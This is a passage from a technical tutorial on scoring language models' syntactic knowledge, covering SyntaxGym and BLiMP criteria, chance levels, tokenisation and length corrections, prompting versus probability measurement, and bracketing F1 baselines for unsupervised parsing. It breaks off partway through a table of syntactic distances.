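Both models meet the two simple conditions. "Found" is less surprising after "forgotten" than after "kicked" (9 bits against 12), and less surprising with "who was" than without (8 or 11 bits against 12). Only Model X satisfies the inequality between differences. In Model X, replacing "kicked" with "forgotten" lowers the surprisal of "found" by 3 bits when "who was" is absent and by only 0.5 bits when it is present. In Model Y, the same replacement lowers it by 3 bits without "who was" and by 4 bits with it.

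The inequality between differences tests whether the surprise at "found" comes from misreading "kicked" as the main verb. "Who was" rules out that reading, so the choice of verb should make little difference after it. In Model Y, the verb makes more difference after "who was" than without it. Something other than a wrong analysis must therefore contribute to the surprise, perhaps that people who are kicked seldom go on to find things. Psychologists call this a test for an interaction. Rearranging the terms gives an equivalent form that is easier to check, *S*<sub>A</sub> + *S*<sub>D</sub> > *S*<sub>B</sub> + *S*<sub>C</sub>. Model X satisfies it (19.5 against 17), but Model Y does not (19 against 20).

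How strict a criterion should be is partly a matter of judgment. Hu, Gauthier and colleagues tested a construction in which the first verb determines what can follow "was". "What the worker did was board the plane" and "What the worker repaired was the plane" are both fine, but "\*What the worker repaired was board the plane" is not. "What the worker did was the plane" is merely odd, since "did" could mean "fixed". The researchers therefore required only that the two mismatched sentences have a higher total surprisal than the two good ones, not that each mismatch be more surprising than its matching version.

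### What guessing would score

If a pass requires two unrelated inequalities to hold, a model that assigned surprisals at random would satisfy each half the time and both a quarter of the time. Chance is therefore 25 per cent for SyntaxGym's suites on agreement, reflexive pronouns and filler-gap dependencies, and 50 per cent for the few suites with a single inequality.

When inequalities share a term, the chance of passing them all has to be found by counting orders, because multiplying the separate chances does not work. Four surprisals can come in 24 orders. The suites on "any" and "ever" have three inequalities among four conditions, and five of the 24 orders satisfy them all, so chance is about 21 per cent (the paper gives 5/32, or about 16 per cent). In the garden-path suite, six orders always pass and two more pass or fail depending on the size of the gaps between surprisals, so chance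 is between 25 and 33 per cent, although the paper puts it below 25. These corrections are small, and the overall figure of about 25 per cent is still a fair summary.

The chance level for the same sentences can differ between papers. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, turned SyntaxGym's inequalities into separate pairs of whole sentences and left out the suites with more complicated criteria. Guessing would score 50 per cent on that version, so an accuracy of 55 per cent is barely above chance. Under the original rule, the same accuracy would be more than twice the chance level.

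### The SG score

The SG score, or syntactic generalisation score, is a model's average accuracy over the SyntaxGym suites:

$$\mathrm{SG} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i=1}^{n_k} \mathrm{pass}_{k,i}$$

Here *K* is the number of suites (34 in the 2020 study), *n*<sub>k</sub> is the number of items in suite *k*, and pass<sub>k,i</sub> is 1 if the model satisfies every inequality for item *i* and 0 otherwise. A model that passes 20 of 25 items in one suite and 8 of 20 in another has accuracies of 80 and 40 per cent, so its SG score over the two is 60 per cent. Pooling the items would give 28 out of 45, or 62 per cent.

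The SG score weights every suite equally, so a grammatical phenomenon counts for more when more suites test it. Six suites test reflexive pronouns and only two test centre embedding, in which one clause interrupts another ("The painting that the artist painted deteriorated"). Improving by ten points on all the reflexive suites therefore raises the score three times as much as the same improvement on centre embedding. BLiMP's overall accuracy has a similar bias, since nine of its 67 sets test which verbs take which objects and subjects, and only two test ellipsis.

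### What an average hides

The accuracies that Warstadt and colleagues published for the original BLiMP test in 2019 show that an average can hide a lot of variation. The LSTM in the table is a type of neural network that processes text one word at a time and was standard before Transformers. All figures are percentages.

| | LSTM | Transformer-XL | GPT-2 | Individual people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
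| All of BLiMP | 69.8 | 69.6 | 81.5 | 88.6 |
| Reflexive pronoun agreement | 91.7 | 94.1 | 99.6 | 97.5 |
| Ellipsis | 67.6 | 77.2 | 86.6 | 85.0 |
| Irregular verb forms | 89.1 | 78.2 | 84.1 | 97.0 |
| Island effects | 46.6 | 48.4 | 70.6 | 84.9 |

The LSTM and Transformer-XL score about the same overall, but the LSTM scores about 11 points higher on irregular verb forms and about 10 points lower on ellipsis. GPT-2 scores seven points below people overall. It scores higher than they do on reflexive pronouns but 14 points lower on island effects, which are limits on where a filler-gap dependency can leave its gap ("\*Which is John fixing bikes?").

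A score for one phenomenon can be misleading. In BLiMP's filler-gap sets, all the models more or less succeeded when the ungrammatical sentence lacked a gap it needed, but they failed when it had a gap it should not have. Warstadt and colleagues concluded that the successes did not clearly come from a general rule linking fillers to gaps, since such a rule would cover both cases.

Accuracy also ignores the size of a preference. In the garden-path item, a model with surprisals of 12, 11.9, 11.9 and 11.85 bits passes just as Model X does. *A Targeted Assessment of Incremental Processing in Neural Language Models and Humans* (Wilcox, Vani and Levy, 2021) measured the size of preferences as well as accuracy. People read sentences from 16 of the SyntaxGym suites one word at a time, choosing at each step between the real next word and a distractor. A slower choice means that the word is harder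 to process. Thirty people completed each item. The human equivalent of a model's accuracy was the share of comparisons in which people took less time on the critical region in the grammatical version. On this score people and four language models were about equal.

The researchers then estimated how many milliseconds each bit of surprisal adds to people's reaction times (12 for GPT-2's surprisals) and used this to convert the models' preferences into predicted delays. The predictions fell short of the real delays by an average of 95 milliseconds for GPT-2 and 107 to 126 for the other three models. GPT-2's differences in surprisal would have had to be about four times as large to fall within the range of the human results on 90 per cent of the tests. The researchers cite data from the same kind of task in which reaction times keep rising beyond 20 bits, which counts against the objection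 that they stop rising in proportion to surprisal when a word is very unexpected. The models were right about as often as people but much less sensitive to the errors. All four models date from 2020 or earlier, so the size of the shortfall may not hold for current ones, but it cannot be measured from accuracy alone in any model.

### Words in several pieces

When a word consists of several tokens, its probability is the product of the tokens' probabilities, so its surprisal is the sum of their surprisals.

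This creates a trap when one form of a word is the beginning of the other. Suppose that a tokeniser, the program that splits the text, keeps "embarrass" whole and splits "embarrasses" into "embarrass" and "es". After "The farmer near the clerks", the singular verb has the probability

$$P(\text{embarrasses} \mid C) = P(\text{embarrass} \mid C) \times P(\text{es} \mid C, \text{embarrass})$$

If a tokeniser splits "embarrasses" into "embarrass" and "es", the word's probability is the product of the two tokens' probabilities, so it can never exceed the probability of "embarrass". Every model would therefore fail every such item with a singular subject if the comparison covered only the verb. Extending the critical region to the next word, or comparing whole sentences, solves this. The plural version's score then includes the probability of the next word after "embarrass", which is low if the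 model gives "es" a high probability.

Models that work with whole words have a different problem, because they replace words outside their vocabulary with a placeholder. The LSTM that Warstadt and colleagues tested did 5.2 points worse on agreement with irregular nouns than with regular ones. They attribute this to irregular nouns missing from its vocabulary, such as "theses" and "alumni", rather than to difficulty with irregular plurals.

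Many models assign no probability to the first token unless a start-of-text marker comes before it. This matters for pairs such as "No authors that the security guards like have ever been famous" and "\*The authors that no security guards like have ever been famous". If the program skips the first word, the score includes the surprisal of "no" only for the ungrammatical sentence.

### Length and word frequency

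Every extra token adds surprisal, so whole-sentence probability favours the shorter sentence. BLiMP's pairs match in the number of vocabulary entries, but an entry can be one word ("visit") or two ("drop by"), and words vary in how many tokens they have. One correction is to divide by the number of tokens, *N*:

$$\mathrm{MeanLP}(s) = \frac{1}{N} \log P(s)$$

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large comparison of models on many benchmarks, scores BLiMP by average log probability per token. Using this average instead of total log probability can reverse a result. Suppose a grammatical sentence has eight tokens and 40 bits of surprisal, and its ungrammatical partner has ten tokens and 45 bits. The grammatical sentence has the higher total probability, but it averages 5 bits per token and the ungrammatical one averages 4.5, so the ungrammatical sentence gets the better per-token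 score. This can easily happen when the wrong form of a word is split into more tokens, because the later tokens of a word are usually easy to predict and lower the average surprisal.

Frequent words are another source of bias. The syntactic log-odds ratio (SLOR) corrects for both length and frequency:

$$\mathrm{SLOR}(s) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[ \log P(w_i \mid w_1 \ldots w_{i-1}) - \log p(w_i) \big]$$

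The term *p*(*w*<sub>i</sub>) is the word's frequency in text overall, so each bracket measures how much more probable the context makes the word. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues show that the average of these brackets is a standard measure of statistical association between words and their contexts. For example, suppose that after "The farmer near the clerks" a model gives "know" a surprisal of 9 bits and "knows" 10 bits, while their frequencies alone would give them 10 and 13 bits. If the other words make no difference, the model fails the pair on whole-sentence probability. It passes on SLOR because the context makes "knows" eight times as probable as usual and "know" only twice as probable.

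Both results are correct. The first shows that the model would produce the ungrammatical form more often. The second shows that the singular subject still raises the probability of the singular verb more than that of the plural one. If two sentences consist of the same tokens in a different order, length and frequency cancel out and all three rules agree.

SLOR also requires an estimate of word frequencies in the training data, which developers seldom publish. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues used a sample of a million web documents instead. Among the scores they tried on unpaired sentences, SLOR and the mean log probability separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences best, though still poorly. For closely matched pairs, total probability is the simplest choice. If the sentences in a pair often differ in token count, it is worth scoring them with a second rule to check whether the conclusion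 changes.

### Models that fill in blanks

Some language models, such as Google's BERT from 2018, learn by filling in hidden words with the help of the words on both sides. They have no probability for the next word, so the formulas above do not apply. The usual substitute is the pseudo-log-likelihood. One hides each word in turn, records the log probability that the model gives to the right word, and adds these up:

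$$\mathrm{PLL}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(w_i \mid w_1 \ldots w_{i-1}, w_{i+1} \ldots w_N)$$

This score is enough to rank the two sentences of a pair, but it is not the probability of a sentence, so it can't be converted to a perplexity comparable with a left-to-right model's. When a word has several tokens, one should hide them together, because the visible pieces make the hidden one too easy to guess. Hu, Gauthier and colleagues left out bidirectional models. Many of their suites depend on what a reader expects before the rest of the sentence arrives, and a model that can see "her way back home" has strong evidence about the structure before it predicts "found".

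### When a model returns no probabilities

Companies that sell access to a model often return only the text it generates. In 2023, OpenAI stopped providing arbitrary token probabilities for one of its few remaining models that offered them. Researchers can still get probabilities from models with downloadable weights, but to test a closed model they have to ask it for a judgment.

Researchers can show a model one sentence and ask whether it is grammatical, or show it both sentences and ask which is better. The second method needs to control for any preference for whichever option comes first. *CxMP* (2026), a set of pairs about the meanings of grammatical constructions, labels the two sentences A and B at random, presents each pair separately, and instructs GPT-5 to choose the more likely one. A stricter method is to run every pair in both orders. A model that always answers "A" then scores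 exactly 50 per cent, and the bias is visible in its answers.

When a model judges single sentences, the measure should not reward it for always giving the same answer. If 80 per cent of the sentences are grammatical, a model that always outputs "yes" is right 80 per cent of the time. Hu and Levy used balanced accuracy, the mean of the success rates on grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, which gives this model 50 per cent.

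### Asking against measuring

Hu and Levy compared the two approaches on 735 pairs from SyntaxGym and BLiMP, using six models from OpenAI and Google. For pairs such as "Every child has studied" and "\*Every child have studied", they measured the probability of each sentence. They also asked the models about each sentence alone ("Is the following sentence a good sentence of English?") and about the two together, with three wordings of each question. Measuring probabilities was nearly always the most accurate method. Every model that did better than chance when asked about single sentences improved when asked to compare the two. Across the paper's experiments, the models' answers matched their probabilities less closely the further the question was from predicting the next word.

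Their explanation is that a model must both apply a rule and report the result, so a model that answers wrongly may still have learned the rule. The six models were from 2022 or earlier, and the prompts contained no worked examples, which might have helped.

*Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2023) reached a much more negative conclusion using only direct questions. The researchers asked two versions of GPT-3 and ChatGPT whether each of 80 sentences, half of them ungrammatical, was grammatically correct, and repeated each question ten times. The models were right 59, 56 and 57 per cent of the time. Three quarters of all answers were "yes". The newer GPT-3 version answered "yes" 89 per cent of the time, which works out at about 95 per cent for the grammatical sentences and 84 per cent for the ungrammatical ones. The models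 also changed their answers when asked the same question again. The researchers argued that a speaker who has learned a rule applies it consistently, and so doubted claims that these models had a human-like command of language.

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) replied in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*. They wrote a matching partner for each of the 80 sentences and measured probabilities. The two GPT-3 versions now scored at or near 100 per cent on every phenomenon except centre embedding, where people also scored below chance (47.1 per cent). The less surprising a sentence was relative to its partner, the more often people had accepted it. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues also dispute some of the labels. For instance, 43 per cent of participants accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the original study counts as ungrammatical.

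The models' answers also depended on the wording of the question. People had pressed one of two keys, while the models could answer freely. When Hu, Mahowald and colleagues gave the models the exact instructions that people had received, the bias towards "yes" disappeared in all but the older GPT-3 version. The two GPT-3 versions still scored near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than people by the original labels. The low scores of 2023 were therefore partly due to the prompt and partly due to a limitation that newer models had overcome.

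In reply, Leivada and colleagues objected that minimal pairs gave the models an advantage, because people had judged single sentences while the models were scored on pairs. This is a good reason not to call a score on pairs "human-like judgment", but the score can still be a good measure of sensitivity to a rule.

### Results on newer models

More recent work has found weaknesses in both methods. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) tests eight open models, including instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 and Olmo 3.1. It compares 50 ordinary sentences with ungrammatical versions and with grammatical versions that are less frequent, odd in context, or odd in meaning. It concludes that probability is not a reliable sign of ungrammaticality. A large difference in surprisal does not prove a grammatical error, since strange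 meanings also make sentences improbable. This is less of a problem for pairs whose two sentences express the same message, because any oddity of meaning then affects both.

*Explain-then-Process* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, reasoned to the wrong answer when asked to judge a BLiMP pair. It chose "\*A popsicle that only Danielle admires ever freezes" over the grammatical "Only a popsicle that Danielle admires ever freezes". The paper finds that several models begin by paraphrasing or translating the sentences, which often loses the detail that the judgment depends on, here the position of "only".

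The widest test of current models also relies on questions. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) asked 53 models to judge single sentences in 30 languages. Professional linguists wrote the sentences around rules that English lacks, such as Finnish vowel harmony, which requires the vowels of a suffix to match those of the word. *M-GATE* scored the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect judgments and 0 for guessing or always giving the same answer. The best model reached 0.36. This would correspond to 68 per cent correct if half the sentences were ungrammatical and the model made both kinds of mistake equally often, but the mistakes leaned towards accepting ungrammatical sentences, as they had in 2023. Letting the models reason before answering changed their scores only slightly, and lowered some of them.

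Burkert and colleagues deliberately kept the sentences that were hardest for current models, so 0.36 is weak evidence of how well the models judge ordinary errors. They also did not measure the models' probabilities for these sentences, so it is unclear whether the models had not learned the rules or had learned them but could not report them. To find out, researchers would need to run matched pairs on open models and ask the same models for judgments.

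### What to report

A reader can interpret a score only if the report includes the scoring rule and the chance level. For a test based on probabilities, researchers should report whether they scored whole sentences or critical regions, how they treated words with several tokens, and any correction for length or frequency. For a test based on questions, they should report the exact wording, the order of the options, the number of repetitions, and the model's version and date, because a company can change or withdraw a closed model. The measure should also suit the data. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), for example, uses accuracy only for sets of pairs and the area under the curve (AUC) for single labelled sentences.

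Scores for each phenomenon should accompany the average, together with the number of items behind each. The number of items determines how precise a score is. For an accuracy *p* on *n* independent items, an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval is

$$p \pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

An accuracy of 80 per cent on 25 items has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 64 to 96 per cent, and on 1,000 items from about 77.5 to 82.5 per cent. The second interval is too narrow if the 1,000 items come from one template, because they are not independent examples of the rule. For the SG score, Hu, Gauthier and colleagues used bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the results with replacement and measuring how much the average varies. When two models are tested on the same items, counting the items that only one of them passes is more informative than checking whether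 their intervals overlap.

None of these intervals covers variation from training. Two copies of a model with the same design and data can score differently if they start from different random seeds. Hu, Gauthier and colleagues trained several copies of each model where they could, and Warstadt and colleagues trained their smaller models on five different random samples of text at each size. A paper that claims one design learns grammar better than another should report the spread across such copies. For a single released model, the intervals over items are enough.

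## Computing bracketing F1 and its baselines

Bracketing F1 depends only on which groups of words a model's tree and the linguists' reference tree have in common.

### Precision, recall and F1

A span is a run of neighbouring words, and a parse tree marks some spans as constituents. Let *T* be the set of spans in the predicted tree and *G* the set in the reference tree. Precision is the share of predicted spans that the reference also contains, and recall is the share of reference spans that the prediction also contains:

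$$\mathrm{Precision} = \frac{|T \cap G|}{|T|} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Recall} = \frac{|T \cap G|}{|G|}$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to a count of matches:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \mathrm{Precision} \times \mathrm{Recall}}{\mathrm{Precision} + \mathrm{Recall}} = \frac{2\,|T \cap G|}{|T| + |G|}$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. If the reference has seven spans and the prediction has only one, which is correct, precision is 100 per cent but recall is about 14 per cent, and F1 is 25 per cent.

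The reference trees usually come from the Penn Treebank of English, most often from its *Wall Street Journal* (WSJ) articles, and researchers normally test on section 23 of the WSJ part. The treebank also labels each constituent as a noun phrase, verb phrase and so on. Labelled F1 counts a span as a match only if the label agrees too, so a parser that marked "on the table" as a noun phrase would lose that match. Trees derived from language models seldom have labels that correspond to a linguist's, so researchers report unlabelled F1. *Compound Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars for Grammar Induction* (Kim, Dyer and Rush, 2019) describes a system that developed its own categories, but it scores only the shapes of the trees to avoid having to match those categories to linguistic ones.

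### A worked example

The sentence about the keys has nine words and this reference tree:

[ [ [The keys] [to [the cabinet]] ] [are [on [the table]]] ]

Leaving out the whole sentence, the tree has seven spans of two or more words. The right-branching baseline groups each word with everything after it, whatever the sentence:

[The [keys [to [the [cabinet [are [on [the table]]]]]]]]

This tree also has seven spans below the whole sentence, as does the left-branching tree, which groups each word with everything before it.

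| Reference span | In the right-branching tree | In the left-branching tree |
|---|---|---|
| The keys | no | yes |
| The keys to the cabinet | no | yes |
| to the cabinet | no | no |
| the cabinet | no | no |
| are on the table | yes | no |
| on the table | yes | no |
| the table | yes | no |

The right-branching tree matches three spans out of seven, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 42.9 per cent. The left-branching tree matches two, for an F1 of 28.6 per cent. If the whole sentence also counts as a span, the right-branching tree matches four out of eight and its F1 rises to 50 per cent. Every tree contains that span, so the extra seven points don't measure the quality of the tree.

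### The ceiling on binary trees

Most methods of deriving a tree from a language model produce binary trees, in which every constituent divides into exactly two parts. Penn Treebank trees are often flatter. For "the blue bird sings", the reference is [[the blue bird] sings], which has only one multi-word span below the whole sentence. A binary tree over *n* words always has *n* − 2 such spans, which is two here. The best binary tree contains "the blue bird" and either "the blue" or "blue bird", neither of which is a span in the reference. Its recall is 100 per cent, its precision 50 per cent and its F1 66.7 per cent.

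In general, if the reference has *m* spans below the whole sentence, the highest F1 for a binary tree is

$$F_1^{\max} = \frac{2m}{(n-2)+m}$$

The sentence about the keys has *m* = *n* − 2 = 7, so a binary tree can score 100 per cent on it. To find the ceiling for a whole treebank, researchers split every flat constituent into pairs and score the result against the original trees. *Unsupervised Parsing via Constituency Tests* (2020) makes these splits arbitrarily, which doesn't affect the score because any split keeps all the reference spans. Recall is therefore perfect, and only precision falls. Kim and colleagues put the ceiling at 84.7 per cent over all the spans in section 23. This corresponds to a precision of about 73 per cent, so more than a quarter of the brackets in even the best binary trees are there only because the trees have to be binary.

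Some researchers binarise the reference trees instead. This removes the ceiling but adds brackets that no linguist assigned. If binarisation turns the noun phrase into [the [blue bird]], "blue bird" counts as correct and "the blue" as an error.

### Why published figures are hard to compare

Published F1 scores for the right-branching baseline on the Penn Treebank range from 13.1 in *Finding Syntactic Representations in Neural Stacks* (2019) to 61.7 in Drozdov, Verga and colleagues (2019), *Unsupervised Latent Tree Induction with Deep Inside-Outside Recursive Autoencoders*. The baseline uses no model or training and builds its trees the same way each time, so the differences come from the choice of sentences, the treatment of the reference trees and the scoring. Li, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Comparison of Unsupervised Constituency Parsing Methods*, concluded that results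 in this field are often not directly comparable for such reasons, and proposed standard settings.

Punctuation has the largest effect. Penn Treebank trees attach the final full stop at the top, outside the verb phrase. In a right-branching tree, every span runs to the end of the sentence and so includes the full stop. Adding a full stop to the sentence about the keys turns "the table" into "the table ." in the right-branching tree. All three matches disappear, and the tree's F1 falls from 42.9 per cent to zero. In one evaluation, Drozdov and colleagues kept punctuation, binarised the reference and counted whole-sentence spans. The right-branching baseline had an F1 of 16.5, below the 21.4 of random trees. In another evaluation, without punctuation and with the original trees, it had 40.7 on sentences of up to 40 words. In *Improved Latent Tree Induction with Distant Supervision via Span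 Constraints*, Xu, Drozdov and colleagues (2021) justify leaving punctuation out of the scoring on the grounds that, for a system that has never seen a treebank, attaching commas and full stops consistently matters more than attaching them where the annotation guidelines require.

Limits on sentence length also change the score, because short sentences have fewer possible trees. According to Kim and colleagues, right-branching trees have an F1 of 39.5 on all of section 23 and 58.5 on its sentences of up to ten words. Sets of sentences this short are usually called "WSJ-10", but the name has two meanings. Shen, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Language Modeling by Jointly Learning Syntax and Lexicon*, used the 7,422 sentences in the whole WSJ part that have ten words or fewer after punctuation is removed, and their ceiling for binary trees was 88.1. Kim and colleagues used only the short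 sentences of section 23, and their ceiling was 82.1.

Researchers also have to decide which spans count. Those working on parsing without labelled data usually ignore trivial spans (single words and the whole sentence). They also collapse unary chains, in which one constituent contains only one other and both cover the same words. In an example from *Unsupervised Language Acquisition*, a tree for "Show me the meal" had intuitively correct brackets but a recall of only 33 per cent, because the reference contained extra unary constituents.

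Sentence-level F1 is the mean of the individual sentences' scores, while corpus-level F1 pools the spans of all sentences before computing a single score. Suppose a test set contains only the sentence about the keys and "The cat chased the dog". The right-branching tree matches three of seven spans in the first sentence and two of three in the second ("chased the dog" and "the dog"). Sentence-level F1 is the mean of 42.9 and 66.7, or 54.8 per cent. Corpus-level F1 is 5 out of 10, or 50 per cent, because the longer sentence has more weight. Including the whole-sentence spans raises corpus-level F1 to 7 out of 12, or 58.3 per cent.

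The last of these procedures is close to that of EVALB, a program by Satoshi Sekine and Michael Collins. According to the documentation of Stanford NLP's *Evalb*, a Java version, the program is the common standard for evaluating constituency parsers. Maveli and Cohen (2021), in *Co-training an Unsupervised Constituency Parser with Weak Supervision*, note that, unlike the script that Kim and colleagues released, EVALB pools spans over the corpus, includes whole-sentence spans and counts duplicates. Naming EVALB does not fully specify how F1 was computed, however. UFAL, a computational linguistics institute in Prague, notes that users can configure the program, and that the PARSEVAL measure it is based on originally involved many further preprocessing steps.

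Finally, both trees must have the same words, so researchers have to join a language model's tokens into the treebank's words before scoring. Matching the words is harder for speech, where a system may detect the wrong number of them. *Cascading and Direct Approaches to Unsupervised Constituency Parsing on Spoken Sentences* (2023) therefore first aligns the predicted words with the real ones by their timing in the recording.

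### Baselines under one protocol

Kim and colleagues provide a consistent set of baselines for unlabelled F1. They removed punctuation, ignored trivial spans and compared binary trees with the original, non-binary reference trees. The English sentences come from section 23 of the Penn Treebank and the Chinese ones from the Penn Chinese Treebank test set.

| Tree | English, sentence-level | English, up to 10 words, sentence-level | English, corpus-level | Chinese, sentence-level |
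|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-branching | 8.7 | 17.4 | 6.0 | 9.7 |
| Random | 19.2 | 31.8 | 16.4 | 15.7 |
| Right-branching | 39.5 | 58.5 | 36.1 | 20.0 |
| Best binary tree | 84.3 | 82.1 | 84.7 | 81.1 |

This protocol is still common. For example, *Unsupervised Parsing by Searching for Frequent Word Sequences among Sentences with Equivalent Predicate-Argument Structures* (2024) reports sentence-level F1, excluding punctuation and trivial spans, for ten languages, including Basque, Hebrew and Korean.

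An English score of 50 is therefore about ten points above the score of a tree that ignores the words and 34 points below the best possible score, or roughly a quarter of the way from one to the other.

Random trees score well above zero because short constituents are easy to hit by accident. If all binary trees over *n* words are equally likely, the probability that one of them contains a particular span of *ℓ* words is

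$$P(\ell, n) = \frac{C_{\ell-1}\, C_{n-\ell}}{C_{n-1}}$$

where *C*<sub>k</sub>, the *k*-th Catalan number, is the number of binary trees over *k* + 1 words. Nine words have 1,430 binary trees, and any given pair of neighbours is a constituent in 429 of them, or 30 per cent. For a span of five words the figure is 14 per cent. Adding up the probabilities for the seven reference spans in the sentence about the keys gives 1.55 expected matches, so a random tree has an expected F1 of 22 per cent. Dyer, Melis and Blunsom (2019), in *A Critical Analysis of Biased Parsers in Unsupervised Parsing*, estimated the average for section 23 by simulation and got 18.3, close to the figure in the table.

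### Branching direction in English and other languages

Right-branching trees do well in English because English usually puts the main word of a phrase before the material that completes it. Verbs come before their objects, prepositions before their noun phrases, and "that" before the clause it introduces. Phrases at the end of a sentence therefore nest and share the same last word, as in "are on the table", "on the table" and "the table". The right-branching tree contains all of these phrases, but none of those inside a subject of several words, because they don't reach the end of the sentence.

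Japanese has the opposite order. "Read a book" is *hon o yomu*, literally "book", an object marker and "read", which groups as [[hon o] yomu]. On a Japanese treebank, Maveli and Cohen report an F1 of 29.4 for left-branching trees and 9.8 for right-branching ones, with a ceiling of 76.5. They used EVALB, so these figures are not comparable with those in the table, but left-branching clearly scores higher than right-branching, the reverse of English. A system that scored 20 on this treebank would have about twice the F1 of the right-branching baseline but would still score below the left-branching one, which requires no knowledge of Japanese.

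Chinese is in between. *On the Branching Bias of Syntax Extracted from Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) classes it with English as right-branching, and describes German as leaning to the left. Chinese verbs come before their objects, but relative clauses and other modifiers come before the noun. In the table, right-branching trees score only about four points above random trees for Chinese, compared with twenty for English.

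A system that learned a language's branching direction from text would have learned a real fact about the language, but researchers can also build that direction into a method, deliberately or by accident. Maveli and Cohen started their English parser with examples that assumed right-branching structure. When they assumed left-branching structure instead, the F1 of the parser's first stage fell from 55.9 to 11.2. Dyer and colleagues found that a popular way of turning a model's internal activity into trees favours right-branching ones, which inflates scores in English. They argue that studies of how structure can be learned from text should use methods that do not favour a particular language. Testing a method on a left-branching language is a simple check for this bias.

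### When the treebank and the tree disagree

A tree's bracketing F1 depends partly on which syntactic analysis the reference follows, because linguists do not all draw the same trees. In the Penn Treebank style, "the keys" is a constituent and "to the cabinet" attaches to it. Another common analysis first groups "keys to the cabinet" and then adds "the". A tree that follows this second analysis, and agrees with the reference everywhere else, has six matches out of seven and an F1 of 85.7 per cent.

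Flat noun phrases cause similar losses. Maveli and Cohen list "the [stock market]" among their parser's most common mistakes. The Penn Treebank has no bracket around "stock market", but the words plainly belong together, and many linguists would add one. They also list "the company ['s $488 million in 1988]", which contradicts the treebank, where the possessive "'s" is grouped with "the company". Even this bracket fits a common analysis, in which "'s" is a determiner like "the" and combines first with the words after it.

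F1 gives the same penalty to every predicted bracket that is not in the reference, whether or not it contradicts the reference. If the reference treats "the blue bird" as a flat phrase in "the blue bird sings", a bracket around "blue bird" is compatible with it, whereas one around "bird sings" contradicts it by crossing the boundary of that phrase. F1 also penalises "the blue" as much as "blue bird", although only "blue bird" is a sensible addition. Counting crossing brackets separately would show how many of the mismatches contradict the treebank.

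Shi, Livescu and Gimpel (2020), in *On the Role of Supervision in Unsupervised Constituency Parsing*, point out that a parser with a low F1 may be producing good trees that clash with the treebank's conventions. They suggest testing whether its trees help in another task, such as translation. Differing conventions can reasonably explain an individual mismatch, but they are a weaker explanation for a low total score. A parser that differed from the treebank only in its treatment of "the" would still score far above the right-branching baseline. So would one that only added brackets inside flat phrases, since the ceiling already allows for those brackets.

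An F1 well above all the baselines shows that the trees contain information about English constituents, because arbitrary trees rarely match so many of them. A low F1 may mean that the model has not learned the structure, that the method failed to extract it, or that the model represents it differently from the treebank. Recall by constituent type helps narrow these down, and it works even for unlabelled trees because the labels come from the reference. The best system in Kim and colleagues' comparison found 74.7 per cent of the noun phrases but only 41.7 per cent of the verb phrases, a gap that a difference in the treatment of noun phrases could not explain.

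Reference trees may come from an automatic parser instead of a linguist. Drozdov and colleagues, for example, also tested on MultiNLI, a collection of sentences from several genres, using trees produced by a parser. They caution that such a score measures how well a system reproduces another program's output, and that parsers trained on news text often do much worse on other kinds of text.

### Reading an F1 figure

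- Find the right-branching score in the same table. For section 23 of the Penn Treebank, 39.5 indicates Kim and colleagues' protocol and 36.1 its corpus-level version. A figure in the teens suggests that the researchers kept the punctuation or binarised the reference. If two papers give different values on the same sentences, their other scores are not comparable either.
- Compare the score with the left-branching and random baselines as well, especially for a language other than English. The baseline to beat is the highest of them.
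- Look for the ceiling. If the predicted trees are binary and the reference trees are not, 100 per cent is out of reach.
- Check which sentences the researchers used, including any limit on length, and whether "WSJ-10" means short sentences from the test section or from the whole WSJ part.
- Check whether trivial spans count, and whether the average is over sentences or over the corpus. If the paper only names a program, look for its settings.
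- Check how the researchers prepared the text. Kim and colleagues reported 55.2 for their system with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, but Shi and colleagues got 39.2 with 35,000 words, and they attribute most of the difference to vocabulary size.
- See whether the figure is an average or the best of several training runs. The four runs behind Kim and colleagues' 55.2 included one that reached 60.1.
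- Ask whether the researchers used any labelled trees to choose settings, since a score obtained that way is not purely the result of learning from text.
- Read some of the mismatched trees. A list of the commonest errors shows whether they are differences of convention or real mistakes.

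## Getting a parse tree out of a language model

A plain language model doesn't output trees, so researchers have designed models that need a tree to make their predictions, derived trees from the internal activity of ordinary models, and asked chat models to write trees. In each case, F1 evaluates the model together with the procedure that produces the tree, so a high score may be due to either.

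### Models that build trees as they learn to predict

The Parsing-Reading-Predict Network (PRPN), which Shen and colleagues introduced in 2017, learns from plain text. For each word it calculates a syntactic distance, a number that should be high where a large constituent begins. The calculation uses only the word itself and the few words before it. The distances then limit which earlier words the model can use. When PRPN processes word *t*, it multiplies the weight of each earlier word *i* by a gate:

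$$g_i^t = \prod_{j=i+1}^{t-1} \alpha_j^t \qquad\qquad \alpha_j^t = \frac{\mathrm{hardtanh}\big(\tau\,(d_t - d_j)\big) + 1}{2}$$

Here *d*<sub>j</sub> is the distance at word *j*, τ is a constant, and hardtanh limits values to between −1 and 1. The factor α is 1 when *d*<sub>t</sub> is clearly larger than *d*<sub>j</sub> and 0 when it is clearly smaller. From any word, the model can therefore look back only as far as the nearest earlier word with a larger distance. Training uses no trees and adjusts the distances only because a gate that hides a useful word makes the next word harder to predict.

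To turn the distances into brackets, the procedure first finds the word with the highest distance. The words before it form one constituent, and that word and everything after it form another. The procedure then repeats this step on the words before that word and on the words after it, until only single words remain. The table gives invented distances for the sentence from the previous sections.

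| Word | The | keys | to | the | cabinet | are | on | the | table |
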